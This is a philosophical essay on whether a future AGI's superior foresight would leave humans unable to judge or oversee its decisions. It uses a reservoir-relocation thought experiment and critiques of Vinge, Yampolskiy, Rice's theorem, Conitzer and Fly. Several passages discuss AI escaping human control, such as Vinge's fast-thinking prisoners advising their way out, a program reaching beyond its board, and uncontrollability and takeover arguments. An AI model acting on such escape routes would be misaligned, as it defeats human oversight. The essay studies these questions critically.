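# The asymmetry between humans and a future artificial general intelligence, and what it means for ethics

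## The argument and the terms it uses

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Some philosophers and computer scientists expect a future AGI to foresee consequences and find options that people cannot, and to act on them in ways that people could not check or undo. On most accounts, moral reasoning depends partly on predicting an act's consequences, so if these writers are right, human moral reasoning may fail when the stakes are highest.

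Suppose a government asks an AGI how to secure the country's water supply. The AGI recommends draining two reservoirs and moving forty thousand people off a river plain, and predicts that this will prevent a famine in forty years. Its reasoning consists of millions of linked inferences about rainfall, soil and migration. After a year of work, the ministry's hydrologists can confirm many of the individual inferences but can't see why together they support this policy. The harm starts immediately, but nobody can check the prediction for decades. By then, the officials who approved the plan will have retired and the villages will be gone.

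*Automation Without Understanding* (2026) argues that institutions already face a mild form of this, because they have begun to delegate judgement to systems whose reasoning they cannot fully examine. When the consequences are serious, someone must be able to ask what the system optimised, what evidence it left out, and whether it answered the question people asked. The water ministry can ask all of this, but it cannot tell a good answer from a bad one.

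### AGI and superintelligence

Much of the literature behind the argument concerns superintelligence, an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains. Writers often use "superintelligence" and "AGI" interchangeably, as *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) points out, but the difference matters here because an AGI that only equals one human has no advantage in insight. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the level at a well-educated individual, excluding the superhuman combined knowledge of many such people. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) puts it at roughly the median human. A system at either level would be no better than the hydrologists at seeing forty years ahead, and under many definitions it would be worse.

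Genewein and colleagues set a far higher standard for superintelligence. The system must reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology, and it must do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. They add that even this system would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent.

An AGI with ordinary human insight could still have other advantages. Better hardware would make it think faster, and its operators could copy it together with everything it had learned. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, called fast thinking alone "weak superhumanity". He argued that prisoners who thought a million times faster than their jailers would, over the years, come up with helpful advice that incidentally set them free. "Strong superhumanity" would involve more than speed. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand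 dog years, would produce any human insight.

It is unclear how far speed and numbers can substitute for insight. A million copies of a competent hydrologist would examine more policies than any ministry could, and might well find a good one the ministry had missed. But each copy would use reasoning that a human hydrologist could follow, given time.

Yampolskiy (2021), in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, rejects the distinction between AGI and superintelligence. He counts an agent as general only if it can learn anything that any agent can learn, which humans cannot. The AI researcher Yann LeCun gives the example that if a surgeon randomly scrambled the million or so fibres of an infant's optic nerve, the child would never learn to see as well as other people do. An AGI in this sense surpasses human insight by definition, but it does not follow that anyone will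 build one.

The looser definitions have a different weakness. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that defining AGI as matching or exceeding humans specifies no set of tests, no rule for combining the scores and no pass mark. Whoever claims to have built an AGI therefore also picks the tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that definitions based on economically valuable work, as used by OpenAI and others, leave open which tasks count and what "most" of them means. So the label alone is poor evidence about a system's forty-year forecasts, because a system could earn it on writing, coding and analysis, where people can check the answers within a week.

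### The argument in four steps

The argument runs as follows.

1. An AGI foresees consequences and options that humans cannot.
2. It can act on them, and humans cannot check or reverse what it does.
3. What is right depends at least partly on consequences.
4. So humans cannot judge, or competently make, the decisions that matter most.

A related, better-known argument is that an intelligence gap makes AI uncontrollable, because the abler party can model, predict and exploit the less able one, who can then neither control it nor bargain with it. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down what speakers on AI risk say into chains of inference, and finds six chains, from four speakers, that make this argument. It also finds fourteen chains, from twelve speakers, in which a superintelligence with the wrong goals eliminates humanity. The moral argument does not depend on the AGI having the wrong goals.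 In the water case, the AGI may have exactly the same goals as the ministry, and the ministry still cannot tell whether to follow its recommendation.

The conclusion does not follow from the premises as they stand. "Cannot foresee" might mean that people would never have thought of the option themselves, or that they could not recognise its merits even after a patient explanation. Step 1 rules out human judgement only if the phrase has the second meaning. The words "at least partly" in step 3 also allow for considerations that people can assess today, so the argument needs the further premise that, in the biggest decisions, the consequences humans cannot foresee outweigh everything else. Humans could also make decisions less well than an AGI and still be competent to make them. A country doctor who knows less than a specialist can still be fit to treat patients, though in some cases the doctor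 certainly ought to call the specialist.

### Cognitive, practical and ethical asymmetry

These steps involve three claimed gaps between humans and an AGI. Cognitive asymmetry is the gap in what they can foresee, conceive and understand. Practical asymmetry is the gap in what they can do, including how far each can check, stop or reverse the other's actions. Ethical asymmetry is a difference in moral insight, obligations and authority which, according to the argument, would follow from the other two, although each of the three can exist without the others.

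Alan Turing described a cognitive gap without a practical one. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes a 1951 passage in which Turing imagined machines that think better than people do but that people keep subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments. Even then, humans would, as a species, "feel greatly humbled".

The mathematician Norbert Wiener worried that a practical gap could exist between humans and machines without a cognitive one. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he argued that machines that do not surpass human intelligence in any way can still escape human correction, because they act faster than people can work out what they are doing. In his example, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output may go bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months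 earlier. Wiener allowed that people might, in principle, eventually understand any machine they can build, though that understanding may come too late.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) writes this relation as a difference:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

Here C_AI stands for the consequential capabilities of AI systems at time t, and C_control for the combined capacity of developers, governments and technical safeguards to understand, monitor, constrain and interrupt what those systems do. The gap widens whenever C_AI grows faster than C_control. Both quantities are schematic, and the direction of the trend does not determine whether control is adequate. Safeguards may keep an adequate margin while the gap widens, and a gap that holds steady may already be unsafe. Control could become inadequate even if AI surpassed humans in only a few domains.

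Ethical asymmetry can exist without the other two. A minister and an adviser may be equally clever and equally able to obstruct each other, but only the minister has the authority to decide, because an election or appointment conferred it. Nor does ethical asymmetry follow automatically from the other two. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, takes from the political philosopher David Estlund the "expert/boss fallacy", the mistake of inferring from someone's superior knowledge that they have a right to rule. Fly (2025), in *The Ethical Event Horizon*, leaves open whether wider foresight would even amount to better ethics, or only to more information.

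So evidence for one gap is weak evidence for the next. If the AGI had a long record of accurate forecasts, that would support step 1, but it would not show whether the ministry could cancel the plan in year five or who may order forty thousand people to move.

### Moral theories, kinds of ignorance and hidden reasoning

Step 3 affects the main families of moral theory unequally. Consequentialism holds that an act is right when its consequences are at least as good as those of any alternative. Deontology holds that duties and rights forbid or require some acts even when violating them would bring better results. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, mention strict constraints against murdering or stealing from a person, and the idea that one must treat a person as an end and not only as a means. Virtue ethics asks what someone of good character, who is honest,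 just and practically wise, would do. In the river plain case, a consequentialist mainly wants to know whether the famine would have come. A deontologist asks whether the state may take people's homes without their consent, and a virtue ethicist asks whether an official who acts on reasons nobody can follow is being brave or reckless. Most deontologists and virtue ethicists give outcomes some weight, so they can accept step 3 as worded, but they can also judge much of the case without waiting forty years.

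People can be ignorant of consequences in several ways. Under risk, a person knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities, as an insurer with good mortality tables roughly does. Under uncertainty, the person can list the outcomes but has no sound basis for assigning probabilities. Unawareness is not having thought of a possibility at all. Bostrom and Yudkowsky illustrate this with engineering examples. The designers of a nuclear reactor foresee how valves and computers might fail and guard against those failures, whereas a toaster catches fire when somebody puts cloth in it because its design never allowed for cloth. Cluelessness is having no adequate basis for judging which of two acts has the better total consequences, and both uncertainty and unawareness can cause it. Unpredictability is the inability to say in advance which specific actions an agent will take, even when its goal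 is known. The programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not foresee its moves, though they had good reason to expect those moves to win.

The ministry's failure to follow the AGI's reasons could also have two sources. Reasoning is opaque when it stays hidden for lack of access or tools, and could become readable. Rost's example is COMPAS, software that estimates how likely an offender is to reoffend. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult it, with warnings. COMPAS is a simple statistical model, but outsiders could not read it because its developer claimed a trade secret. Reasoning is incomprehensible when humans could not follow it even with full access. Disclosure rules and better tools may fix opacity, but if the reasoning is incomprehensible, the ministry can judge the AGI only by its track record, and in this case the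 decisive result arrives after forty years. Rost expects incomprehensibility to be the normal condition of a superintelligence, because its advantage comes from mental operations that humans cannot perform. That inference seems too quick, since an agent may find an answer by a search no human could carry out and still be able to state reasons that a human can check.

Rost also separates bounded from radical asymmetry. In a bounded asymmetry, the overseers can still assess the more capable party independently. For example, legislators know less economics than central bankers, but with help from staff economists they can see whether inflation is on target. In a radical asymmetry, the overseers can no longer make such assessments well enough. Rost treats the boundary as gradual, so the asymmetry with the same AGI might be bounded for a well-staffed ministry and radical for a small town.

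If the ministry goes ahead anyway, it may be relying on the AGI's forecast that a famine is coming, as governments rely on expert forecasts every day. If it also takes the AGI's word that preventing the famine justifies the loss of the villages, it is engaging in moral deference, which means adopting another's moral judgement because of who made it, without grasping the reasons.

### From the intelligence explosion to the gap itself

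The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea of runaway machine intelligence its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design one better still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

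Vinge quoted the passage in 1993 and complained that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. He argued that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. Vinge also made the cognitive gap central to the argument. He wrote that science-fiction writers, whose job is to extrapolate, had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future" and that it was getting closer.

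Researchers on AI safety later treated the intelligence explosion as a practical problem. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, describes it as a possible cause of catastrophe. *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, repeats Good's line about the last invention but uses the newer term "superintelligence". Bostrom and Yudkowsky's joint chapter comes closest to the present argument. It argues that designers of a general AI cannot list in advance every situation it will meet, so they must specify good behaviour by its distant consequences, which the system must work out. People would then have to verify what the system was trying to do, since they could not check its conduct in every setting.

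In 2025 and 2026 several papers made the gap itself their subject, whatever its cause. Fly proposes an "ethical event horizon", past which a less intelligent party cannot grasp what is morally at stake, and Rost argues that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled are roughly equal in cognitive ability. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, goes further than Good by asking what would follow if an AI system had an ethics of its own. Such a system, for Lu, would have to derive its own moral principles, intend to act on them, and revise them when it finds them inconsistent. Lu denies that current language models derive principles in this sense, so the inquiry is conditional. In the four steps, the AGI differs from people only in seeing further along the chain of consequences. Lu's inquiry raises the possibility that it would also disagree with them about which consequences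 are good.

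## Why a less able agent cannot predict an abler one

The first step of the argument, that an AGI would foresee what people cannot, draws on a problem Vinge encountered as a science-fiction writer. After publishing a story about a chimpanzee with artificially enhanced intelligence, Vinge tried to write one about an enhanced human. The editor John Campbell rejected it, saying "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that writers should keep such characters offstage, or show them only as children, in disguise or gone senile. *Vinge's Law*, an entry on the AI safety reference site Arbital, gives Yudkowsky's version, which is that characters cannot be much smarter than their authors, because an author would have to be that smart to really know how such a character would think.

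Authors can use a few tricks to portray characters smarter than themselves. They can choose only puzzles that the character is able to solve, plant the means of solving them several chapters early, and decree that a clever-looking plan works. The novelist Larry Niven observed that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. These tricks work because the author has more time than the character or starts from the answer. They let an author portray what Vinge called weak superhumanity, a mind that differs from a human one only in speed, but they don't help much with strong superhumanity.

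### Vinge's principle and its relatives

Outside fiction, the rule is called Vinge's principle. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states that less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in domains too complicated for perfect play. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's move in every position could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. The principle doesn't apply to tic-tac-toe, which most adults can learn to play perfectly. A superintelligence could at best draw against someone who had, and its moves would hold no deep surprises.

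People who can't predict an agent's moves may still be confident about the result. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes how observers become less sure of an agent's next action and surer of the final outcome as the agent gets abler. Suppose a spectator assigns a probability to each of Deep Blue's legal moves on every turn, and a second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using those probabilities. The spectator has the same expectations about each player's next move, but should expect Deep Blue to do far better. If Deep Blue makes a move to which the spectator gave a 2% chance, it has probably found something the spectator missed, but if RandomBlue makes the same move, the move is probably bad. The spectator knows that Deep Blue picks the move with the highest estimated chance of winning, but the probabilities don't reflect this.

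Deep Blue's programmers relied on knowledge of this sort. Yudkowsky points out in *Vingean reflection* that they had studied how it searched through possible continuations and concluded that it was trying to win and was good at it. Whoever builds an abler agent must likewise approve the design without knowing the agent's future decisions. An agent that rewrites its own code faces the same problem with its successor. *New report* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2015) presents work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on how such an agent could reason reliably about its future versions. In the formal theory, the agent may reason about every action its successor might take, but may not assume it knows which one the successor will choose. The water ministry would be in a similar position if it put an AGI in charge of the reservoirs for the next forty years.

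Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain when people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice within the game, but not in the room where they play, because the novice knows that it won't tip the table over. Even a program that is worse than people overall can be uncontainable, because it may search among options that people rarely consider. Yudkowsky thinks this explains most anecdotes about AI systems doing surprising things.

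In the weak form of uncontainability, people fail to think of an option but could see its merit if shown it. In the strong form, they would not recognise it as a solution even if they saw the plan. An eleventh-century householder who wanted a cooler house would understand running river water over the walls. The same person would not understand a sketch of an air conditioner, because they would not know how pressure affects temperature or that electricity can drive a compressor.

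Strong uncontainability is weaker than step 1 needs. Under the definition in LessWrong's *strong uncontainability*, the observer does not see the strategy's value until someone supplies the background facts, and a patient teacher could presumably supply them to the householder. A further question is whether people lack the concepts to understand some options, no matter how much they are taught.

### Yampolskiy's proof

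In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) tried to prove by contradiction that nobody can precisely and consistently predict which specific actions a superintelligence will take to reach its goals, even if they know the goals.

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. Then the person can make the same decisions.
3. That makes the person as smart as the superintelligence.
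4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.
5. So the supposition in step 1 is false.

If "decisions" means all decisions, the proof shows only that the person will get at least one wrong. A clerk could predict 999 of every 1,000 recommendations without contradicting it, provided the superintelligence did better on the remaining one. If "decisions" means only some of them, step 3 fails, because a beginner can predict a grandmaster's only legal move without being as good a player. Yampolskiy (2020) specified "All Actions" in the longer title of the journal version, and he accepts in the text that statistical prediction can do better than chance.

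If people failed to predict only one decision in a thousand, it might still be the one about the reservoirs. The proof doesn't show how many decisions people would miss, or which. Yampolskiy's rule of thumb that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence can't hold everywhere. If a chess position has twenty legal moves and a spectator thinks them equally likely, learning the actual move conveys log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits of information, however strong the player is. This limit doesn't apply when nobody can list the options.

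The proof also assumes that intelligence is a single scale with the superintelligence above everyone. It therefore doesn't cover an AGI that only matches people, and it only partly covers a system that is better than people at some tasks and worse at others. People might predict such a mixed system's mistakes quite well in the areas where they know more than it does. One commenter on Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* argues that designers should aim for control methods that work across a wide range of abilities, which would include these mixed cases.

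Step 2 also has a gap, because a person can predict a decision without being able to think of it. An engineer with a copy of Deep Blue can run it on the current position and read off the move. Arbital's statement of the principle allows for this by adding the words "without machine aid". One reader of the entry objected that a person could, in principle, work through all of Deep Blue's calculations on paper, and doubted that the program was more intelligent than people at all. On that view, it might just be faster. A defender of the proof could reply that a person with a copy is, as a team, as able as the original. That seems right, but it limits the proof to people without tools, so the proof doesn't cover ministries, which have computers.

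Running a copy of an agent to predict what it will do is less help outside chess. In chess, the copy needs only the position on the board, whereas the AGI's recommendation in year twelve will depend on rain that has not yet fallen. Even if a copy showed the ministry what the AGI would advise, the ministry would still have to find out whether the advice was good.

People can often recognise a good decision that they would never have found, and the proof does not rule this out. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) provides some evidence from chess. The researchers studied AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself, and selected ideas that its games expressed better than human games did. Four grandmasters looked for the best move in positions that illustrated these ideas, and an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice. They scored between 0 and 38%.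 After studying AlphaZero's calculations, they scored between 42 and 58% on new positions that involved the same ideas.

Each grandmaster saw only twelve or sixteen positions at each stage, so the smallest gain, from 38 to 44%, amounts to one extra correct answer. All four studied the calculations, which left no comparison group, so some of the gain could come from easier positions in the second test. Their comments seem to me more informative than the scores alone, though they come from only four people. In one position, for example, a grandmaster had moved a bishop to its natural square.

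AlphaZero had sent the bishop further up the board, provoked a pawn move that weakened the black king's defences, and then retreated to that square. The weakness made a later queen sacrifice possible. Once shown the line, the grandmaster called the move "clever" and explained why it worked, so AlphaZero was uncontainable for that player only in the weak sense. Teaching another idea, playing for space while behind in material, failed with a grandmaster who had found AlphaZero's move before studying the idea but missed it in the later test.

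### Forecasting the winner

Chess ratings show how far apart the two kinds of prediction can be. In the Elo rating system, a player who faces an opponent rated D points higher has an expected score of

E = 1/(1 + 10^(D/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half, so a player's expected score is the chance of winning plus half the chance of drawing, as University at Buffalo's *Value and Points Expectation* (2025) sets out. For a gap of 800 points, 10^(800/400) is 100, so the weaker player's expected score is 1/(1 + 100), or about 0.01. That is equivalent to one win in 101 games with no draws, or two draws in 101 with no wins. The stronger player therefore wins 98 or 99% of the time, and a spectator who barely knows the rules can forecast the result with that much confidence.

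Forecasting the moves is far harder. Suppose the stronger player makes forty moves and a very good spectator has a 90% chance of guessing each one, independently of the rest. The chance of guessing all forty is 0.9^40, about 1.5%. With a 50% chance per move, it falls to roughly one in a trillion.

We can confidently predict who will win a chess match only when the gap in ability is large. With a gap of 100 Elo points, the weaker player's expected score is 0.36, and upsets are common. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3.5 to 2.5 in 1997, according to University at Buffalo's *Chess and Informatics*. Under the Elo formula, that score corresponds to a lead of only about 58 points. Deep Blue's programmers could be much less certain that it would win than that it would try to.

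### What the chess forecast takes for granted

The spectator knows what both players want, which moves the rules allow and what counts as winning. People observing an AGI at work in the world may know none of these things.

Yampolskiy concedes that in most real cases people may not know a system's goal precisely, or may know it only in terms as abstract as "make the world better". They could try to infer it from past behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how far this can go when the setting changes. It assumes that an AI system chooses whatever is best according to its internal model of the world, and that this model is accurate about the effects of the system's actions in the setting where people have watched it.

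In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure affects. A hospital wants to use it for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a set level. Two internal models fit the existing records equally well, but one favours the first treatment and the other the second. To rule out a treatment, observers must show that the AI would expect better results from the alternative under every model that fits the records. This means the alternative's guaranteed advantage, on a scale from −1 to 1, must be above zero. It is −0.4 for one treatment and −0.8 for the other, so the observers can't rule out either.

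With other records the figure is positive, and observers can prove that the AI will avoid certain decisions. But past behaviour rules out no decisions if the AI learns that conditions have changed in some unspecified way, or if it pursues a substitute goal whose relation to the observed one is unknown. The AI doesn't have to be more intelligent than its observers for this to happen, since even a fairly unintelligent system with a hidden model of the world would pose the same problem.

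Some predictions can be made without knowing an agent's goal, but they are so broad that they would not help the ministry much. Arbital's contributors imagine finding a huge alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables. Engineers could infer that it moves energy efficiently without knowing what the energy is for. Bostrom, in a comment that Yampolskiy reproduces, predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space in a sphere at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He added that its creators' values might indicate what kind of world it would eventually produce, which assumes that the creators manage to give it those values.

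The rules of the real world are also less settled than those of chess. Yudkowsky notes that even a tic-tac-toe program could have options beyond the board if it could turn its circuits into a radio, reach the internet and pay a bystander to punch its opponent. The laws of physics are fixed, but people know them incompletely, and an agent can break human laws and agreements. Those who expect strong uncontainability point to human psychology, where new ways to exploit people have often come as a surprise. They also argue that people in the tenth century could not have known what people in the twentieth would be unable to do. Their opponents point to domains that people understand well. For example, even an arbitrarily smart agent should be unable to turn lead into gold by ordinary chemistry. The physicist Michael Nielsen proposes using physical law in this way to exclude possibilities, which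 seems the most promising route to partial prediction. The ministry can be sure that no plan will make water flow uphill without a supply of energy, but it cannot be as sure how forty thousand displaced people will behave.

Chess players agree on what checkmate is, and games end within hours. The Elo forecast is based on the results of many past games, but an AGI would have no comparable record of preventing famines forty years ahead. An AGI also may not be facing a weaker opponent. Deep Blue only had to outplay Kasparov, whereas the best available plan against a famine can still fail because of the weather.

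How the AGI reaches its goal matters too. A spectator who only wants to know who will win can ignore which pieces are captured, but in the river plain case the route to the goal includes emptying the villages. Yampolskiy observes that there are infinitely many paths to any desirable state, and that most of them are unsafe or have bad side effects. So even if the ministry justifiably believed that the AGI would achieve its goal, it would still be ignorant of much that it has to judge.

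### Results about all possible programs

Other arguments come from the theory of computation and do not compare levels of intelligence. Under Rice's theorem, proved in 1953, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, explain why no verifier can judge every program correctly. Suppose a verifier could inspect any program and report correctly whether all its outputs are acceptable. Someone could then write a program that runs the verifier on its own code, produces an unacceptable output if the verifier approves it, and produces only acceptable outputs if the verifier rejects it. The verifier would be wrong about this program in both cases. Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) used similar reasoning to argue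 that no general procedure can settle whether an AI system would harm people or whether people could contain it.

Every verifier fails on some program, but it does not follow that a single program defeats every verifier. For any particular program, the question "are all its outputs acceptable?" has a definite answer, so a trivial algorithm that prints the correct "yes" or "no" exists. The difficulty is knowing which word it should print. Engineers can sometimes find out by proof. Melo and colleagues point out that engineers can start from components with proven properties and combine them only in ways that preserve those properties. This method produces an unlimited number of systems that Rice's theorem does not rule out verifying.

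A network that always finishes its calculation on inputs of fixed length is also decidable in principle, since someone could test every input. But there are 2^L possible inputs of L bits, and at 300 bits, less than one line of text, that is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Melo and colleagues suggest a method that needs less computation, in which a separate judge function checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a safe default. Somebody still has to write a judge that can distinguish acceptable outputs from unacceptable ones, and the ministry cannot do that for its reservoir plan.

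Yampolskiy (2020) grants in *On Controllability of AI* that engineers can fully verify a fixed tic-tac-toe program, but argues that safety research must prepare for the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. This is a reasonable way to allocate research effort, but Rice's theorem supports the argument less well, because the theorem covers every possible program, including contrived ones that no one would deploy.

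Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies to Melo and colleagues. He accepts that checking one fixed, finite system is possible in principle, but argues that it may be hopeless in practice. Chess, for example, has a finite number of positions, around 10^44, but no computer could examine them all. He then considers systems that rewrite themselves. If a method of rewriting makes at least some safe programs unsafe, then under certain technical conditions no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the rewrite will change its safety status.

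The theorem is too weak to support Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion that only systems that have stopped changing what they compute can have lasting certificates of safety. For example, a program could rewrite itself every night so that it prints 1, then 1/2, then 1/3, and so on. What it computes would never stop changing, yet a short proof by induction shows that it would never print a number above 1. Whether anyone could restrict a useful AGI to changes with proofs of this kind is an open engineering problem. Gumbau Mezquita argues that such restrictions always limit the freedom to self-modify, take time to check or make the guarantee less exact, and he may well be right.

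The physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to find out what happens at step one million is to run all the steps. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* combines this idea with undecidability and concludes that any sufficiently powerful AI will behave irreducibly and unpredictably. But a process can be irreducible in its details and still predictable in outline. The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, whom Yampolskiy cites, found irreducible processes whose large-scale behaviour they could predict with a simpler model. In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, Wolfram writes of "pockets of reducibility" and associates human concepts with them. Hydrologists use such a pocket when they forecast a river's flow without tracking its molecules.

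These limits would bind the AGI as well. Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, argues that any algorithmic agent faces limits on what it can deduce and on how far ahead it can predict, and that it cannot verify in general where its own predictions stop being reliable. In a chaotic system, small measurement errors grow exponentially. If an error starts at size δ and grows at rate λ, it reaches an unacceptable size Δ after roughly

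T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

When errors grow quickly, better measurement extends a forecast surprisingly little. If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, instruments a thousand times more precise extend it by about twenty days, and greater intelligence cannot make the remaining errors grow more slowly. Average rainfall over decades may be easier to predict than the weather on a given day. But if a famine depends on a few particular storms forty years from now, neither humans nor an AGI can foresee it.

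## Options and moral considerations humans may be unable to conceive

In the stronger version of step 1, people would lack some of the concepts an AGI uses, which is a deeper limit than being unable to predict what it will do. They would be unable to understand some of its options, or what is morally at stake in them, even if the AGI hid nothing and spent years explaining. The eleventh-century householder who was baffled by the air conditioner, by contrast, could have understood it after learning some physics.

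Nobody can give an example of an option that no human could conceive, because giving one would require conceiving it. One way around this is to consider how humans would look to a less intelligent being.

### Humans who serve ants

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer supposes that ants have somehow aligned humans with the ants' interests. The humans do what the ants want as the ants themselves understand it, which may differ from what humans think is best for ants. Conitzer assumes that the ants' technique has worked, so the only remaining difficulty is deciding what the humans should do. Conitzer also assumes that ants and, by analogy, people keep roughly the brains they have now.

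Seven short fictional memoirs by ant-aligned humans describe different arrangements. In the first, the humans build bridges for their colony and spear anteaters, and they find the work deeply satisfying. They have never studied the world, because their alignment covers only tasks that ants understand. When a disease strikes, they calmly continue their tasks while the colonies collapse.

Giving the humans a little more freedom doesn't save the ants. If the humans are allowed to study in their spare time but must act as before, they identify the fungus that causes the disease and do nothing about it. If they are only allowed to share information, they can tell the ants where food and predators are, but they can't explain infection to them. Conitzer compares this arrangement with proposals for an AI that only answers questions. If the humans are allowed to act on their theories, but only in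 ways that ants recognise, they lead infected ants away from the colony. They aren't allowed to develop an antifungal, because no ant could understand one, and many colonies die.

The remaining memoirs include human actions that ants can't understand. In one, the humans get so much satisfaction from killing anteaters that they farm them, drop them beside the colonies and spear them, sometimes too late to protect the ants. Readers familiar with the usual stories about misdirected AI could predict this mistake, but the ants could not have foreseen anteater farms and would be unable to understand what one is even afterwards.

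In another memoir, the humans may do anything except alter what the ants hold sacred. They fill the galaxy with laboratories to protect the ants of one planet from disease, meteorites and the ageing sun, but never take an ant into space, because that would change the ant hill. In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences works out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides that some ants should travel at close to the speed of light, so they can watch other colonies develop quickly.

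Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, because ants that could understand relativity would be different from the ants that exist. If the council gave up and maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be acting largely on its own view of what is good for ants. Conitzer therefore thinks a superintelligence might be hard to instruct even if it wanted to obey. Its options would probably include some to which human concepts are "an awkward fit at best". Instructions limited to human concepts would rule out the equivalent of the antifungal, while broader permission would allow the equivalent of the anteater farm.

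New technology has already created mild cases in which existing moral concepts fit poorly. Before hospitals had mechanical ventilators, nobody had to decide whether a patient was alive if the heart was beating but the brain had permanently stopped working. An instruction to keep patients alive would not have settled the matter. Doctors and legislators revised the concept of death after much argument. People might be able to revise their concepts in the same way if an AGI presented them with new options, or they might be as unable to discuss those options as ants are to discuss the definition of death.

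The thought experiment can't settle whether humans face a similar limit, because it stipulates that the ants are incapable of understanding. Conitzer considers the reply that AI may not be able to go far beyond human understanding. On this view, a superintelligence might understand each subject about as well as a very talented person could after a lifetime of study, or a few generations could together, so people could still contribute usefully to its decisions. Conitzer finds it implausible that humans, who appeared so recently, are already near the maximum. Conitzer finds it more plausible that language and culture let people keep extending their understanding, but this reply works only if nothing important lies permanently out of reach.

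Conitzer also thinks much depends on moral realism, the view that there are facts about right and wrong. A realist may be more willing to let a superintelligence find out what those facts require. But the facts might require, in Conitzer's example, that humanity gradually die out and a society of lizards fill the universe.

### The ethical event horizon

The ants face a fixed barrier, whereas Fly describes a boundary that lies further away for more intelligent observers. This boundary is an ethical version of the event horizon, which in cosmology is a limit beyond which an observer cannot see events. It limits how far an observer can trace both past causes and future effects. "Shallow cause" analysis stops at immediate or obvious causes, while "deep cause" analysis follows many interacting causes over decades or centuries. "Shallow effect" projection stops at the obvious results, while "deep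 effect" projection follows them through institutions and across generations.

Fly's main example is the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. People treat this as a single moment. Fly suggests that a superintelligence would see the maintenance schedules, budget decisions and organisational habits that led to the failure, and the personal and economic circumstances that put each worker on that track. It would also foresee how either choice would affect people's mental health, regulators' responses and wider attitudes to such decisions.

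A human author thought of everything on this list. Accident investigators already look into maintenance and budgets, though they take months and miss things. The example therefore shows a large difference in detail and speed, but no concept that people lack. Causes such as budget cuts help settle who is to blame for the runaway trolley, but the person at the switch needs to know what will happen next. Suppose a superintelligence foresaw that diverting the trolley would lead, through a series of bad regulations, to forty more deaths. The person at the switch could never have worked that out, but would understand it if told in one sentence.

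Fly argues that because people can keep only a few things in mind, cultures reduce complicated situations to moral norms and general concepts. It calls these "lossy compressions" because they leave out detail, as a compressed photograph does. A rule against removing people from their land without consent might summarize thousands of cases in which confident planners turned out to be wrong. Someone who could keep all the cases in mind could ask which of them resemble the river plain. The philosopher R. M. Hare similarly imagined an archangel who needs no such rules because it can think everything through. Fly also treats "personhood", "bodily autonomy" and "sanctity of life" as compressions, and suggests they may hide what the two sides of the abortion debate really disagree about.

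This may well be right about some norms, but promises are a counterexample. They are useful because other people can count on them, and people would still need to do so if the promiser had unlimited memory. Fly allows that norms may do more than save memory, and leaves open whether a superintelligence would need compressions of its own. A superintelligence probably would, because any finite system that models a world larger than itself has to leave things out.

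Fly also concedes that the abortion debate may persist because people hold incompatible values, in which case a better memory would not end it. Wider foresight might not bring better ethics either, since moral wisdom might depend on having been vulnerable and mortal. In the water case, the AGI may know exactly how many families will lose touch with each other after the move, but more data of this kind won't determine how much that should count against the plan.

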